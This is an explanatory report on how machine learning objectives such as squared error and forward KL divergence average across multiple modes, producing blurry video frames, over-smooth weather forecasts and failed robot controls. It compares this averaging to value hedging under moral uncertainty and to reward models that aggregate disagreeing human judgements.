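# Averaging across modes in machine learning as an analogue of hedging between values

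## Modes, averages and value hypotheses: the terms and one example

When several quite different answers would be right but a machine learning model must give only one, it often gives something in between. Researchers met this problem early in video prediction, where a neural network sees the first frames of a clip and predicts the next one. Training commonly penalises the squared difference between each predicted pixel and the true one. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015) noted that this produces blurry frames, and that the blur gets worse the further ahead the network predicts. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) traces the blur to the training method, which averages equally plausible continuations into one picture. If a ball may roll left or right, the predicted frame shows a faint ball on each side.

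Averaging also occurs when a system has to act on more than one set of values. Some philosophers hold that a person who is unsure what is good should weigh each rival view by how likely it is to be correct. Chatbot developers commonly fit a single scoring rule to the judgements of many people, who do not all want the same things. Just as a model that is uncertain between two pictures can produce a blur of both, a system that is uncertain between two sets of values might settle on a result that is poor by the standards of each. Whether it does depends largely on what exactly the system averages, and explaining why requires some terms.

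### Outcomes and errors

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome its probability: a forecast of 70% dry and 30% rain is a distribution over two outcomes. A mode is a peak of a distribution, one of the separate outcomes around which the data cluster. Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2017), in *Learning in an Uncertain World*, give the example of a car in the right-hand lane, which will probably go straight on or turn right. Those are two modes, and hardly any car takes a course halfway between them. (Engineers call such data "multimodal", which in this sense has nothing to do with models that handle both text and images.)

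A loss function assigns a number to each error, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over the data. Under squared error, a forecast of 20 degrees for a day that reaches 23 has a loss of 9, and a forecast that misses by twice as much has four times the loss. The loss function determines which single answer is best, and for squared error that is the average of the possible outcomes. The average summarizes the outcomes fairly well when they form one cluster, but when they form two well-separated clusters, as Rupprecht and colleagues point out, it falls in the gap between them, where the probability is low.

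### Utilities and hypotheses

An outcome's utility is a number for how much reason there is to bring it about. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If the perfect cure has a utility of 100, the partial cure 90 and death −100, then drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and drug A has 90. Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the other two is better. Drug A is the best choice because a partial cure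 is worth 90, not because it falls between the other two outcomes. If a partial cure were worth −10, prescribing B or C would have the higher expected utility.

Jill is unsure about a fact, but a person can also be unsure about what matters. A value hypothesis is one candidate account of what is good, written as a utility function. For example, "the welfare of chimpanzees has no moral value" and "the welfare of chimpanzees has significant moral value" belong to different value hypotheses. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis, so someone who finds those two equally likely has a credence of 0.5 in each. Value hedging means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted average utility across the hypotheses. Philosophers usually speak of moral theories, and of an option's "choiceworthiness" rather than its utility, but the calculation has the same form as expected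 utility. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes how credence takes the place of probability and choiceworthiness takes the place of utility.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend value hedging, which they call maximising expected choiceworthiness. In one of their cases, Susan has three options and thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts and that it doesn't. Option A is permissible if it does not count and extremely wrong if it does, option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. For illustration, let "permissible" be 0, "slightly wrong" −1 and "extremely wrong" −10.

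| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no moral value (credence 0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare has significant moral value (credence 0.5) | Credence-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −10 | 0 | −5 |

Option B ranks highest overall, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree with this result, since either alternative risks a grave wrong. Yet Susan is certain that B is wrong, because neither hypothesis ranks it first. B is a compromise between the options that the two hypotheses rank first. The analogy is tempting because B at first glance resembles the blurred frame, which matches no possible future. Whether the resemblance goes deeper depends on how each hypothesis rates the compromise, and B does well here only because both rate it as nearly acceptable.

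The table also depends on the assumption that a −10 in one column is as bad as a −10 in the other. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) show why this matters with an example in which one theory is measured in "micro-utils" and its rival in "utils". The first theory's numbers are a million times larger for no moral reason, so it gets undue weight in the sum. Some philosophers doubt that rival moral theories share any common scale.

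### From human comparisons to a policy

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs or actions. A mobile robot's policy might turn a map of nearby obstacles into a heading, and a language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A reward model is a learned function that gives each output a single score, such as 2.1 for a clear answer to a medical question and −0.4 for an evasive one.

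The two are used together in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions. They then collect people's judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and use those choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. This usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two scores. In the last step, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert adds that RLHF is now just one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Other parts include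 imitation of good answers and rewards for answers that a program can check.

Disagreement between people therefore affects first the scores and then the policy that results from pursuing them, and it could be blurred at either stage. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, stress that the policy is what matters in the end, and that a reward model with good properties need not lead to a policy with the same properties.

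### A point on a line

One small example can illustrate both the prediction problem and the value problem. A system must choose a point on a line. The right answer is +3 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.6. (The average matches the probability of the first answer only by coincidence.) It is not near either answer, since it is 2.4 from +3 and 3.6 from −3.

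An example from prediction is a robot that learns to steer from demonstrations, with an obstacle straight ahead, around zero. In 60% of the demonstrations the route passes on the right, through +3, and in 40% on the left, through −3. The mean is 0.6, and a robot that steers for it hits the obstacle, although no demonstration went there. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, describe this as the central difficulty of learning navigation from recorded examples. The standard method, behaviour cloning, fits a network to the demonstrated actions under squared error, which favours their mean. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports a similar experiment, in which a robot had to push a block past an obstacle to a target. Half of the 100 training demonstrations went left and half went right, and the cloned policy pushed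 the block straight forward.

Real data are seldom as simple as two points on a line. Peng and colleagues generated about 10,000 trajectories with a planner that had access to the whole map, and found that routes that later diverge can overlap in the robot's immediate actions. The modes are then visible in the whole route but not in a single action.

The same numbers can also describe a problem about values, in which the line represents how a government divides a river valley, from all farmland at −3 to all nature reserve at +3. An agent has a credence of 0.6 in a value hypothesis whose ideal outcome is the full reserve, and 0.4 in one whose ideal is the full farm. The credence-weighted average of the two ideals is 0.6 on the line, which makes the valley 60% reserve and 40% farmland. The description so far does not settle whether this is like steering into the obstacle. A reserve covering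 60% of the valley may be worth a good deal to someone who wants the whole valley wild, or it may be worth nothing if the animals need all of it to survive.

Nor has anything yet shown that a value-hedging agent would pick 0.6. Behaviour cloning averages the outcomes, +3 and −3. A hedging agent averages utilities: for each point x on the line it works out

0.6 × U₁(x) + 0.4 × U₂(x),

where U₁ and U₂ are the utility functions of the two hypotheses, and it chooses the x with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman give the same kind of sum as the reward for a learning agent whose moral theories share a scale. Nothing in the formula averages +3 with −3. The point it selects may be 0.6, or +3, or somewhere else, depending on how fast each utility falls away from its ideal, and the two kinds of averaging coincide only for utilities of a particular shape.

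### One unsure agent, or many people who disagree

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 may describe a single agent who is 60% confident that the valley should be a reserve, or a hundred people, sixty of whom want the reserve and forty the farm, each of them certain. Work on moral uncertainty in AI often uses one formalism for both. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) mainly use credences to represent the share of people who hold a theory. If a population is split evenly between judging acts by rules and judging them by consequences, each theory gets 0.5. They note that the same numbers can also express one individual's confidence. Ecoffet and Lehman define a credence as the degree of belief of an agent or its designer, allow a survey of stakeholders to supply it, and elsewhere treat it as the fraction of an imagined electorate.

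The arithmetic is the same whether the weights measure an agent's confidence or count the people who hold each view, but the right result may differ. An uncertain agent should change its credences when it learns something relevant. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room holds an unconscious patient, another holds a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need, and the robot has time to save only one. Its prediction that the blockade will last is hasty and may be wrong, so they cut the weight of the utilitarian case for saving the insulin, by a factor of 0.1 in their formal version. They would let the rule of rescuing people in immediate danger take precedence even if most people favoured utilitarianism. This is a sensible way to adjust confidence but an odd way to adjust a headcount, because nobody has changed their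 mind.

The two cases also differ in who loses from a compromise. If one agent is unsure between two hypotheses and only one is correct, a loss according to the incorrect one is not a real loss. But if sixty people want a reserve in the valley and forty want a farm, all of them have to live with the result, so a loss to either group is real.

Reward models blur this distinction in practice. Standard methods, as Halpern and colleagues describe them, treat the people who supply the comparisons as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That works well on tasks where people largely agree. Where they disagree, fitting one score to everyone becomes a decision about whose preferences prevail rather than an estimate. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers one response to another. They therefore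 cannot distinguish between two ways a figure of 60% could arise: a hundred people could all lean the same way but often waver, or sixty could always prefer one response and forty the other. This report therefore needs to examine both the single agent that hedges between value hypotheses and the reward models and policies that learn from people with different values.

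## Why squared error gives blurry images and forecasts

The best single answer under squared error is 0.6, even though the right answer is always either +3 or −3. Other losses have different best answers, each of which can be derived with a short calculation.

### The best single answer under three losses

Call the outcome Y, its mean m and the answer a. The error a − Y is the sum of two parts, a − m and m − Y. Squaring that sum and averaging over the possible outcomes gives

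E[(a − Y)²] = (a − m)² + 2(a − m) × E[m − Y] + E[(m − Y)²],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. The middle term is zero, because deviations above and below the mean cancel out. The last term is the variance of Y, which no choice of a can change. That leaves (a − m)², which is smallest when a = m. Nothing here depends on whether the outcomes form one cluster or two. In the example the variance is 0.6 × 2.4² + 0.4 × 3.6² = 8.64, so the answer 0.6 has an expected loss of 8.64 and the answer +3 has 8.64 + 2.4² = 14.4. "Mean-seeking" is the term for an objective like this, whose best single answer is the average of the possible outcomes.

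Absolute error is the distance between answer and outcome. Suppose the outcome is +3 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Moving an answer between them slightly to the right brings it closer to +3 and takes it the same distance further from −3. Because +3 is more likely, the expected error keeps falling until the answer reaches +3. In general, the best answer under absolute error is the median, the point with at most half the probability on either side.

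A hit-or-miss loss is 0 for an answer within some small tolerance of the outcome and 1 for any other answer. A near miss has the same loss as a distant one, so the best answer is the highest mode, where outcomes are most concentrated. The tolerance has to be narrow, because if anything within 3 units counted as a hit, the point 0 would be a hit every time.

| Expected loss | Answer −3 | Answer 0.6 | Answer +3 | Best answer |
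|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 21.6 | 8.64 | 14.4 | 0.6 (mean) |
| Absolute error | 3.6 | 2.88 | 2.4 | +3 (median) |
| Narrow hit-or-miss | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | +3 (mode) |

The median and the mode coincide here, but they can differ. If the 60% on the right were split equally between +2.5 and +3.5, the mean would still be 0.6, the median would be +2.5, and the mode would be −3, the most likely single value at 40%. Absolute error also has a weakness, because when two outcomes are equally likely, every answer between them has the same expected error. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* notes that absolute error reduces the blur in predicted frames but doesn't remove it.

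The same result holds separately for each input to a neural network. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, showed that a sufficiently flexible network, trained on squared error with unlimited data, outputs the conditional mean, which is the average of all the targets that go with a given input. The remaining loss is the average variance around that mean. Such training extracts only the mean and this variance from the data. A bell curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 2.9 would therefore give the same best answer and the same remaining loss as the two points at +3 and −3, although the bell curve peaks where the two-point data have no values.

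### From an average to a blur

The squared error of a predicted image is the sum of the squared errors of its pixels. The best prediction for each pixel is therefore its average value across all the plausible images, regardless of the other pixels.

Suppose a sharp vertical edge, black on the left and white on the right, is equally likely to be at any of ten neighbouring positions. Every plausible image has a sharp edge, but their average goes from black to white in ten equal steps, which looks like an edge out of focus. The faint ball on each side of a predicted video frame arises in the same way. Every real frame has exactly one ball, but averaging each pixel separately loses that constraint because it depends on how the pixels combine.

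Predicting the average is a failure only when the input leaves several outcomes possible and their average is not itself a valid outcome. If tomorrow's temperature could be anything from 18 to 22 degrees, a forecast of 20 does no harm, because 20 is also a possible temperature.

In classification, the average is exactly what a user wants, because it gives the probability of each class. These probabilities keep the possibilities separate, whereas averaging pixel values or positions merges them. Suppose a photograph shows either an alpaca or a llama, and the training data code an alpaca as (1, 0) and a llama as (0, 1). If 60% of such photographs show alpacas, the average target is (0.6, 0.4), which correctly gives the probability of each animal. Bishop points out that a user can work out the best decision from these probabilities, whatever loss they assign to each kind of error.

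### The robot arm with two solutions

Bishop demonstrated the effect of ambiguity by using one dataset in both directions. He generated 1,000 points from the formula x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt), adding a little random noise to x. Apart from the noise, each t gives one x, and a small network learned to predict x from t very well. But the curve doubles back on itself, so an x near the middle of its range can come from three ranges of t. A larger network trained to predict t from x fitted the same points badly, even after careful tuning, because its output followed the average of t across those three ranges.

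His second problem was controlling a robot arm that moves in a plane. The arm has two rigid links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long, joined at an elbow. The shoulder and elbow angles determine where the hand is. A controller must work in reverse, finding angles that put the hand at a given target. Over part of the arm's range, two solutions exist, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down.

For instance, if the target is about 0.92 units from the shoulder, the elbow must bend 60 degrees one way or the other. Averaging the two sets of angles gives a straight arm, which points toward the target but puts the hand past it, 1 unit from the shoulder.

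Bishop trained networks on 1,000 random pairs of joint angles and the resulting hand positions, and tested them on 1,000 more. A squared-error network with 20 hidden units missed the target by a root-mean-square distance of 0.0578, nearly 6% of the arm's full length. His alternative, the mixture density network, missed by 0.0053 with only 10 hidden units.

A mixture density network outputs a probability distribution, built as a weighted sum of bell curves. The network gives each curve a weight, a centre and a width, and training adjusts these to make the observed targets as probable as possible. A user who needs a single answer can take the centre of the curve with the largest weight. In the one-dimensional problem, this answer stays close to the real data but jumps from one branch to another as x changes. The user can also still calculate the ordinary mean from the distribution.

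Rupprecht and colleagues instead give the network several outputs, and can still use squared error. For each training example, nearly all of the correction goes to the output closest to the truth. Each output then becomes roughly the average of its own cluster, so in the earlier example two of them could settle near +3 and −3. Rupprecht and colleagues report sharper video frames as the number of outputs grows.

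### Video frames

Early video experiments support this explanation less clearly than one might expect. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* compared several losses on 378 test clips. Each network predicted the next frame from the previous four, and was scored only on the moving parts of the picture. One score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error on which higher is better. The network trained on squared error scored 27.6, lower than the 28.7 scored by the network trained on absolute error.

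A network with two additional losses scored 31.5. One loss compared the contrast between neighbouring pixels in the predicted frame with that in the true frame. The other was adversarial. A second network learned to distinguish real continuations from predicted ones, and the predictor's loss rose whenever the second network classified its output as fake. An average of two futures is easy to distinguish from a real continuation, so this loss favours predicting one of them.

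But PSNR measures squared error, so a network that had minimized squared error would have scored highest. The squared-error network scored lower than copying the last frame did (28.6). It was evidently far from the true conditional mean, and imperfect training may explain some of its blur. The network with the additional losses was also trained further on larger image patches. The experiment shows that the additional losses helped, but it does not isolate averaging as the cause of the blur.

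### Weather forecasts

Machine-learning weather forecasts are a better test, because the models are already very accurate by the measure on which they train. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, uses two successive states of the global atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast days ahead. GraphCast and similar models matched or beat the European weather centre's physics-based system in forecasts up to ten days ahead. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes over-smooth forecasts as a universally recognized flaw of models that make a single forecast. It gives the example of winter storm Eunice in February 2022, which was too weak and too smooth in GraphCast's forecast from 3.5 days before.

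Squared error favors blurry forecasts because of what meteorologists call the "double penalty". A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized both for missing the real storm and for predicting one that didn't happen. Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit one of two places with equal probability. A forecast that picks one place has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 1 + 1 = 2 if it is wrong, an average of 1. A forecast of no storm also has an error of 1. Forecasting a storm of strength 0.5 in both places always gives an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is the lowest expected error, even though that outcome never happens.

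Subich and colleagues turn this into a formula for how much a model should smooth. Let the true quantity vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is then

σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is smallest at σ = ρ. If a detail is only half predictable, in the sense that ρ = 0.5, the best forecast shows it at half its natural strength and has an error of 0.75. A forecast with natural variability and the same correlation has an error of 1. GraphCast followed this rule closely during training. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, the strength of the predicted pattern quickly settled near its correlation with the truth, and the two then rose together as the model improved. When training moved on to forecasts of up to 72 hours, the smoothing increased with the length of the forecast.

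Squared error blurs fine detail most, because the same error in position is a larger fraction of a small feature. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a weather feature as a wave and calculates that a displacement of 50 km produces 1,600 times as much squared error for a thunderstorm-sized feature as for a wave that spans a fifth of the globe. (That figure uses an approximation for small displacements; the exact formula in the same paper gives about 1,300.) The exact formula also implies that a wave displaced by more than a sixth of its length produces more squared error than forecasting no wave. This limit is about 33 km for the small feature and over 1,300 km for the large one. A model can therefore get the large-scale pattern right while losing local extremes such as strong winds.

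Researchers responded with generative ensembles, which add random noise to produce many different forecasts from the same starting conditions. Each forecast can place a storm in one location, and the spread between forecasts shows the uncertainty. Subich and colleagues cite GenCast and AIFS-CRPS as examples. Most of the ensemble models they list still use squared error in training, but for a different task. A diffusion model such as GenCast learns to remove noise from a corrupted atmospheric state, and it makes a forecast by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. The conditional mean guides each step but is not the final output, and randomness is essential to the result. In *PRISM*, Fallah and Yang (2026) study a related kind of image-restoration model and prove in a simplified setting that the output collapses to the conditional mean when no noise is added along the way.

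An ensemble does not guarantee sharp forecasts. Another group built a well-calibrated ensemble from 29 separately trained networks, each of which still gave over-smooth forecasts. A single-forecast model can also be made sharper by changing its loss. Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with a loss that scores the strength of patterns at each scale separately from their correlation with the truth. The retraining took about 26 GPU-days in total, split across four to eight GPUs. It improved the finest detail the model could represent properly from 1,250 km to 160 km, and it also improved predictions of tropical cyclone strength.

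### The price of realistic output

By the formula above, a forecast with natural variability has a higher squared error than the best smooth one. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved that this conflict is general. It begins with a signal that can only be −1, 0 or +1. An observer sees the signal with added random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If all three values are equally common and the observer reads 0.8, the signal is +1 with probability 0.51, 0 with probability 0.38 and −1 with probability 0.10. This distribution, given the reading, is called the posterior. Its mean is 0.41, a value the signal can never take.

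Hit-or-miss loss avoids impossible values because its best answer is always the most probable of the three, but it can leave out a possible value entirely. If the signal is 0 in 20% of cases, +1 in 40% and −1 in 40%, the most probable value is +1 for every positive reading and −1 for every negative one, so 0 disappears from the output.

Blau and Michaeli found both defects in images of handwritten digits. They drew images at random from a set of 54,000 digits and 5,400 blanks, then added noise. Restoring the noisy images with the posterior mean gave blurry digits. Choosing the most probable image gave more blanks as the noise increased. Only one in eleven originals was blank, but because the blanks were identical and every digit image was different, the blank was by far the most common single image.

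Blau and Michaeli distinguish two ways in which a restored image can be good. Distortion is the average error against the true original. Perceptual quality is roughly how hard it is to tell the restored images, as a group, from real ones. An algorithm that ignored its input and returned random photographs would have perfect perceptual quality but very high distortion. Blau and Michaeli prove that as the permitted distortion rises, the best attainable perceptual quality can only improve or stay the same. Near either extreme, a small improvement in one requires a large sacrifice in the other. The theorem applies to every measure of distortion, so choosing a different one cannot remove the conflict, although in their experiments it was milder for measures that compare the content of images.

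Instead of returning the posterior mean, an algorithm can draw one sample at random from the posterior. Over many inputs, its outputs then have exactly the same distribution as real images. Its expected squared error is exactly twice that of the mean, so full realism never requires more than doubling this error.

The proof is short. Fix one observation. Let X be the truth, S the random draw and m the posterior mean. Since X − S = (X − m) − (S − m),

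E[(X − S)²] = E[(X − m)²] + E[(S − m)²] − 2E[(X − m)(S − m)].

X and S have the same distribution, so the first two terms are equal, and each is the expected error of answering m. The last term is zero because X and S are independent once the observation is fixed and both have mean m. The total is therefore twice that expected error. This is true for every observation, so it is also true on average.

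In the example with +3 and −3, the draw and the truth differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Each such error costs 6² = 36, so the expected loss is 17.28, which is 2 × 8.64. Always answering +3 costs less, 14.4, but −3 then never appears. (The same doubling can occur when an agent draws lots between value hypotheses.)

Realistic output never requires more than twice the minimum expected squared error, and often requires less. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) gives the exact amount, with realism measured by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If D is the expected squared error of the mean, and P is the distance between the distribution of its outputs and that of real images, the lowest error for fully realistic output is D + P², and P² is never larger than D. For the half-predictable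 weather detail, if everything follows a bell curve, the smooth forecast has an error of 0.75. Two methods give realistic variability: amplifying that forecast to natural strength, with an error of 1, and drawing from the posterior, with an error of 1.5. Drawing has the lowest error of any realistic method only where the input reveals each aspect of the truth either completely or not at all. The choice between +3 and −3 is such a case, since nothing in the input points to one answer.

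Experiments with image restoration show the same conflict. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge images by a factor of four, and none had both the lowest error and the highest realism. The most realistic had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate. Fallah and Yang restored small photographs of faces after blurring them and adding noise, and varied how the model distributed its own random noise between coarse and fine detail. The setting that added the least noise where the most information was missing had the best accuracy (a PSNR of 25.75) and the worst realism (a Fréchet inception distance of 14.14, where lower means closer to real images). Distributing the noise evenly gave a PSNR of 25.01 and a Fréchet distance of 7.87. Most settings were trained only once, but the gap between these two is far larger than the variation between the repeated runs.

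### When the mean is the right answer

The mean minimizes expected squared error, so if squared error measures what matters, blur is not a mistake and a sharper answer is worse. Blau and Michaeli accept that some applications, such as medical imaging, may need low error more than a natural appearance. A realistic scan drawn at random from the posterior could show a small tumour that the patient does not have. But when squared error is only a convenient score, smoothing can make a model look better than it is. GraphCast's developers ran extra tests to check that their model's apparent skill did not come from smoothing alone.

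The objection is right, and it means the problem is the choice of loss rather than the mean. Developers often use squared error because it is easy to optimize, without asking whether it matches the harm that errors cause. It doesn't for a robot with an obstacle at zero. If the target is +3, squared error penalizes steering for 0.6 less than steering for −3, even though 0.6 leads to a collision and −3 is a clear path.

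Weather warnings have the same problem. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability, bringing gusts of 40 metres per second, while the other town gets 10. The mean forecast is 25 for both. If the authorities issue warnings at 30, neither town gets one, although one of them certainly needs it. A single sharp forecast would warn one town and reassure the other, but it would pick the wrong town half the time. An ensemble of 50 forecasts would put the storm over each town about 25 times, so the authorities could see that each faces a 50% chance of dangerous wind and weigh the harm of a needless warning against the harm of a missing one. That decision depends on the average harm across the possible storms, which can be very different from the harm done by gusts of 25 metres per second in both towns.

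## Divergences that cover every mode and divergences that settle on one

An ensemble can show both possible storm tracks because it gives many forecasts. A model can also output a probability distribution, and training it requires a measure of how far that distribution is from the data. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be computed in two directions. When a model is too simple to represent every mode, minimizing the divergence in one direction produces a compromise between them, while minimizing it in the other usually produces a close fit to a single mode.

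### The two directions

Let p be the distribution of the data and q the distribution of the model. The two directions are

forward KL = Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / q(x)]

reverse KL = Σ q(x) ln[q(x) / p(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x and ln is the natural logarithm. (For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum.) Individual terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when p and q are the same.

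Forward KL weights each outcome by its probability in the data, while reverse KL weights it by its probability under the model. Suppose an outcome makes up 40% of the data but the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. It adds 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.001) = 2.40 to forward KL, and this term grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero. It adds almost nothing to reverse KL (−0.006), because the model hardly ever produces that outcome. Forward KL is therefore called mass-covering, since minimizing it forces the model to give some probability to every outcome in the data.

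Now suppose the model gives 40% to an outcome that makes up only 0.1% of the data. This error barely changes forward KL but raises reverse KL by 2.40. Reverse KL is mode-seeking because it penalizes a model only slightly for leaving out a mode but heavily for placing probability where the data have none.

Most models train on forward KL, often without any mention of the name. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, shows this by splitting the logarithm:

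forward KL = Σ p(x) ln p(x) − Σ p(x) ln q(x).

The first sum depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second is the average log-probability the model gives to the data. Minimizing forward KL is therefore the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. A language model does this when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text.

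Reverse KL is harder to use because it requires p(x) for outcomes that the model produces. A collection of photographs provides examples from p but no way to look up how probable a new picture is. Reverse KL is practical when p is a model that can return probabilities.

### One bell curve for two peaks

Suppose the target has 60% of its probability in a bell curve centred on +3 and 40% in another centred on −3, each with a variance of 1. This is the earlier two-point example with some spread around each answer. The model is a single bell curve with centre m and variance v.

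For this model, the part of forward KL that training can change is

½ ln(2πv) + E[(x − m)²] / (2v),

where E is the average over the target. If v is fixed, only the squared error matters, so training on squared error is maximum likelihood with a bell-curve output of fixed width. The best m is the mean, 0.6. The best v is the target's variance, 9.64, of which 8.64 comes from the distance between the peaks and 1 from the spread within each.

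This curve peaks at 0.6, where the target's density is only 6% of its density at +3. About 25% of the model's samples fall between −1 and +1, a range that holds about 2% of the target's probability.

| Single bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0.6, variance 9.64 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Centre +3, variance 1 | 6.53 | 0.51 |
| Centre −3, variance 1 | 10.13 | 0.92 |

Reverse KL is lowest for the curve on the larger peak. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves that when modes do not overlap, matching one and ignoring the rest gives a reverse KL of −ln(w), where w is that mode's share of the probability. If q matches the larger peak, then p equals 0.6 × q wherever q has any probability, so the ratio q/p is 1/0.6 and its logarithm is 0.51. The same calculation for the smaller peak gives −ln 0.4 = 0.92. These values are almost exact because the peaks here overlap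 very little. The height of a mode does not affect the result, so reverse KL is lower for a broad mode with more probability than for a tall, narrow one with less.

That is true only if the model can fit both modes equally well. *CoDMD* shows that when it can't, the error in fitting a mode adds to the divergence. In the example, the divergence is 0.41 higher for the smaller peak than for the larger one, but a poor fit to the larger peak can outweigh that difference. If the model's standard deviation were fixed at 1 and the larger peak's were 2.5, the poor fit would add 0.50 to the divergence for the larger peak, and the model would settle on the smaller one.

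Training can also end on the smaller peak by accident. The curve at −3 is a local optimum, meaning that any small change to it increases the divergence, so an optimizer that starts nearby will stay there instead of reaching the better solution at +3. Graduate Descent's *Interactive KL Divergence Fitting*, an online demonstration, lets users watch this happen. Under forward KL the curve always ends at the target's mean and variance, whereas under reverse KL it can settle in a different place after each restart.

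The example has a third local optimum, which the term "mode-seeking" tends to obscure: a wide curve centred near 0.5 with a variance of about 7.3. Its reverse KL is about 0.85, lower than that of the narrow curve on the smaller peak. An optimizer that starts with a wide curve can therefore stop at a compromise even under reverse KL. This optimum disappears if the variance is fixed at 1. It also becomes much worse as the peaks move apart. With peaks at +6 and −6, its reverse KL is about 5, while the values for the two narrow curves are still 0.51 and 0.92.

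### Between the two directions

If a model can represent the target exactly, forward and reverse KL are both zero at the same solution, so the choice between them does not affect the ideal result. A model made of two bell curves would recover both peaks under forward KL. Bishop's mixture density networks, which also use maximum likelihood, kept the robot arm's two solutions apart for the same reason. The blurred compromise requires both a mass-covering objective and a model too restricted to cover the modes separately. Real models are always restricted to some degree. Aboulalaâ points out that a language model generally cannot represent the true distribution of text exactly, so training leads at best to the closest distribution the model can represent, as measured by forward KL.

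The two directions are members of a larger family. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls forward KL "inclusive" and reverse KL "exclusive", and uses the family of alpha-divergences to connect them:

D(α) = [1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx] / [α(1 − α)].

The α-divergence becomes forward KL as α approaches 1 and reverse KL as α approaches 0. When α is 1 or more, the model must give some probability to everything the target does, and when α is 0 or less, it must give none to anything to which the target gives none. Between 0 and 1, neither is strictly required.

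Li and Farnia (2023), in *Mode-Seeking Divergences*, prove that for well-separated peaks, every alpha-divergence with α below 1 leads to a best single curve near one of the peaks, and the match improves as the peaks move further apart. The curve therefore does not slide gradually from the mean to a peak as α falls from 1 to 0. In their example, a peak at 0 holds 75% of the probability and a second peak, placed at increasing distances, holds the other 25%. Under reverse KL and several other divergences, the centre of the fitted curve returns to 0 as the second peak moves away, whereas under forward KL it stays a quarter of the way from 0 to the second peak.

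Whether a divergence is mode-seeking in practice depends on how far apart the modes are as well as on its formula. With α = ½ and peaks at +3 and −3, the divergence is about 0.6 for the wide curve centred at 0.6 and about 0.9 for the curve on the larger peak, so minimization still selects the compromise. With peaks at +6 and −6, the figures are about 1.5 and 0.9, so minimization selects the curve on the larger peak.

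Li and Farnia note similar confusion about the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of p and q from an equal mixture of the two. Different researchers had called it mode-seeking, mode-covering, neither, or either one depending on the situation. It is mode-seeking by Li and Farnia's criterion.

### Why variational autoencoders blur

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from the code. It generates new images by decoding random codes. Training maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. The generated images are often blurry, and researchers disagree about whether the blur comes from the likelihood objective or from the assumption, made in many VAEs, that each output follows a bell curve.

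In *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders*, Bredell, Flouris and colleagues (2023) attribute the blur in these models' images partly to the training objective. They argue that the KL divergence heavily penalizes a model for missing real images but not for producing unreal ones, so the model spreads too widely and includes blurry images. They also blame the squared error that results from a Gaussian output distribution. Blurring removes fine detail, but natural images have most of their energy in coarse patterns, so losing that detail adds little to the squared error.

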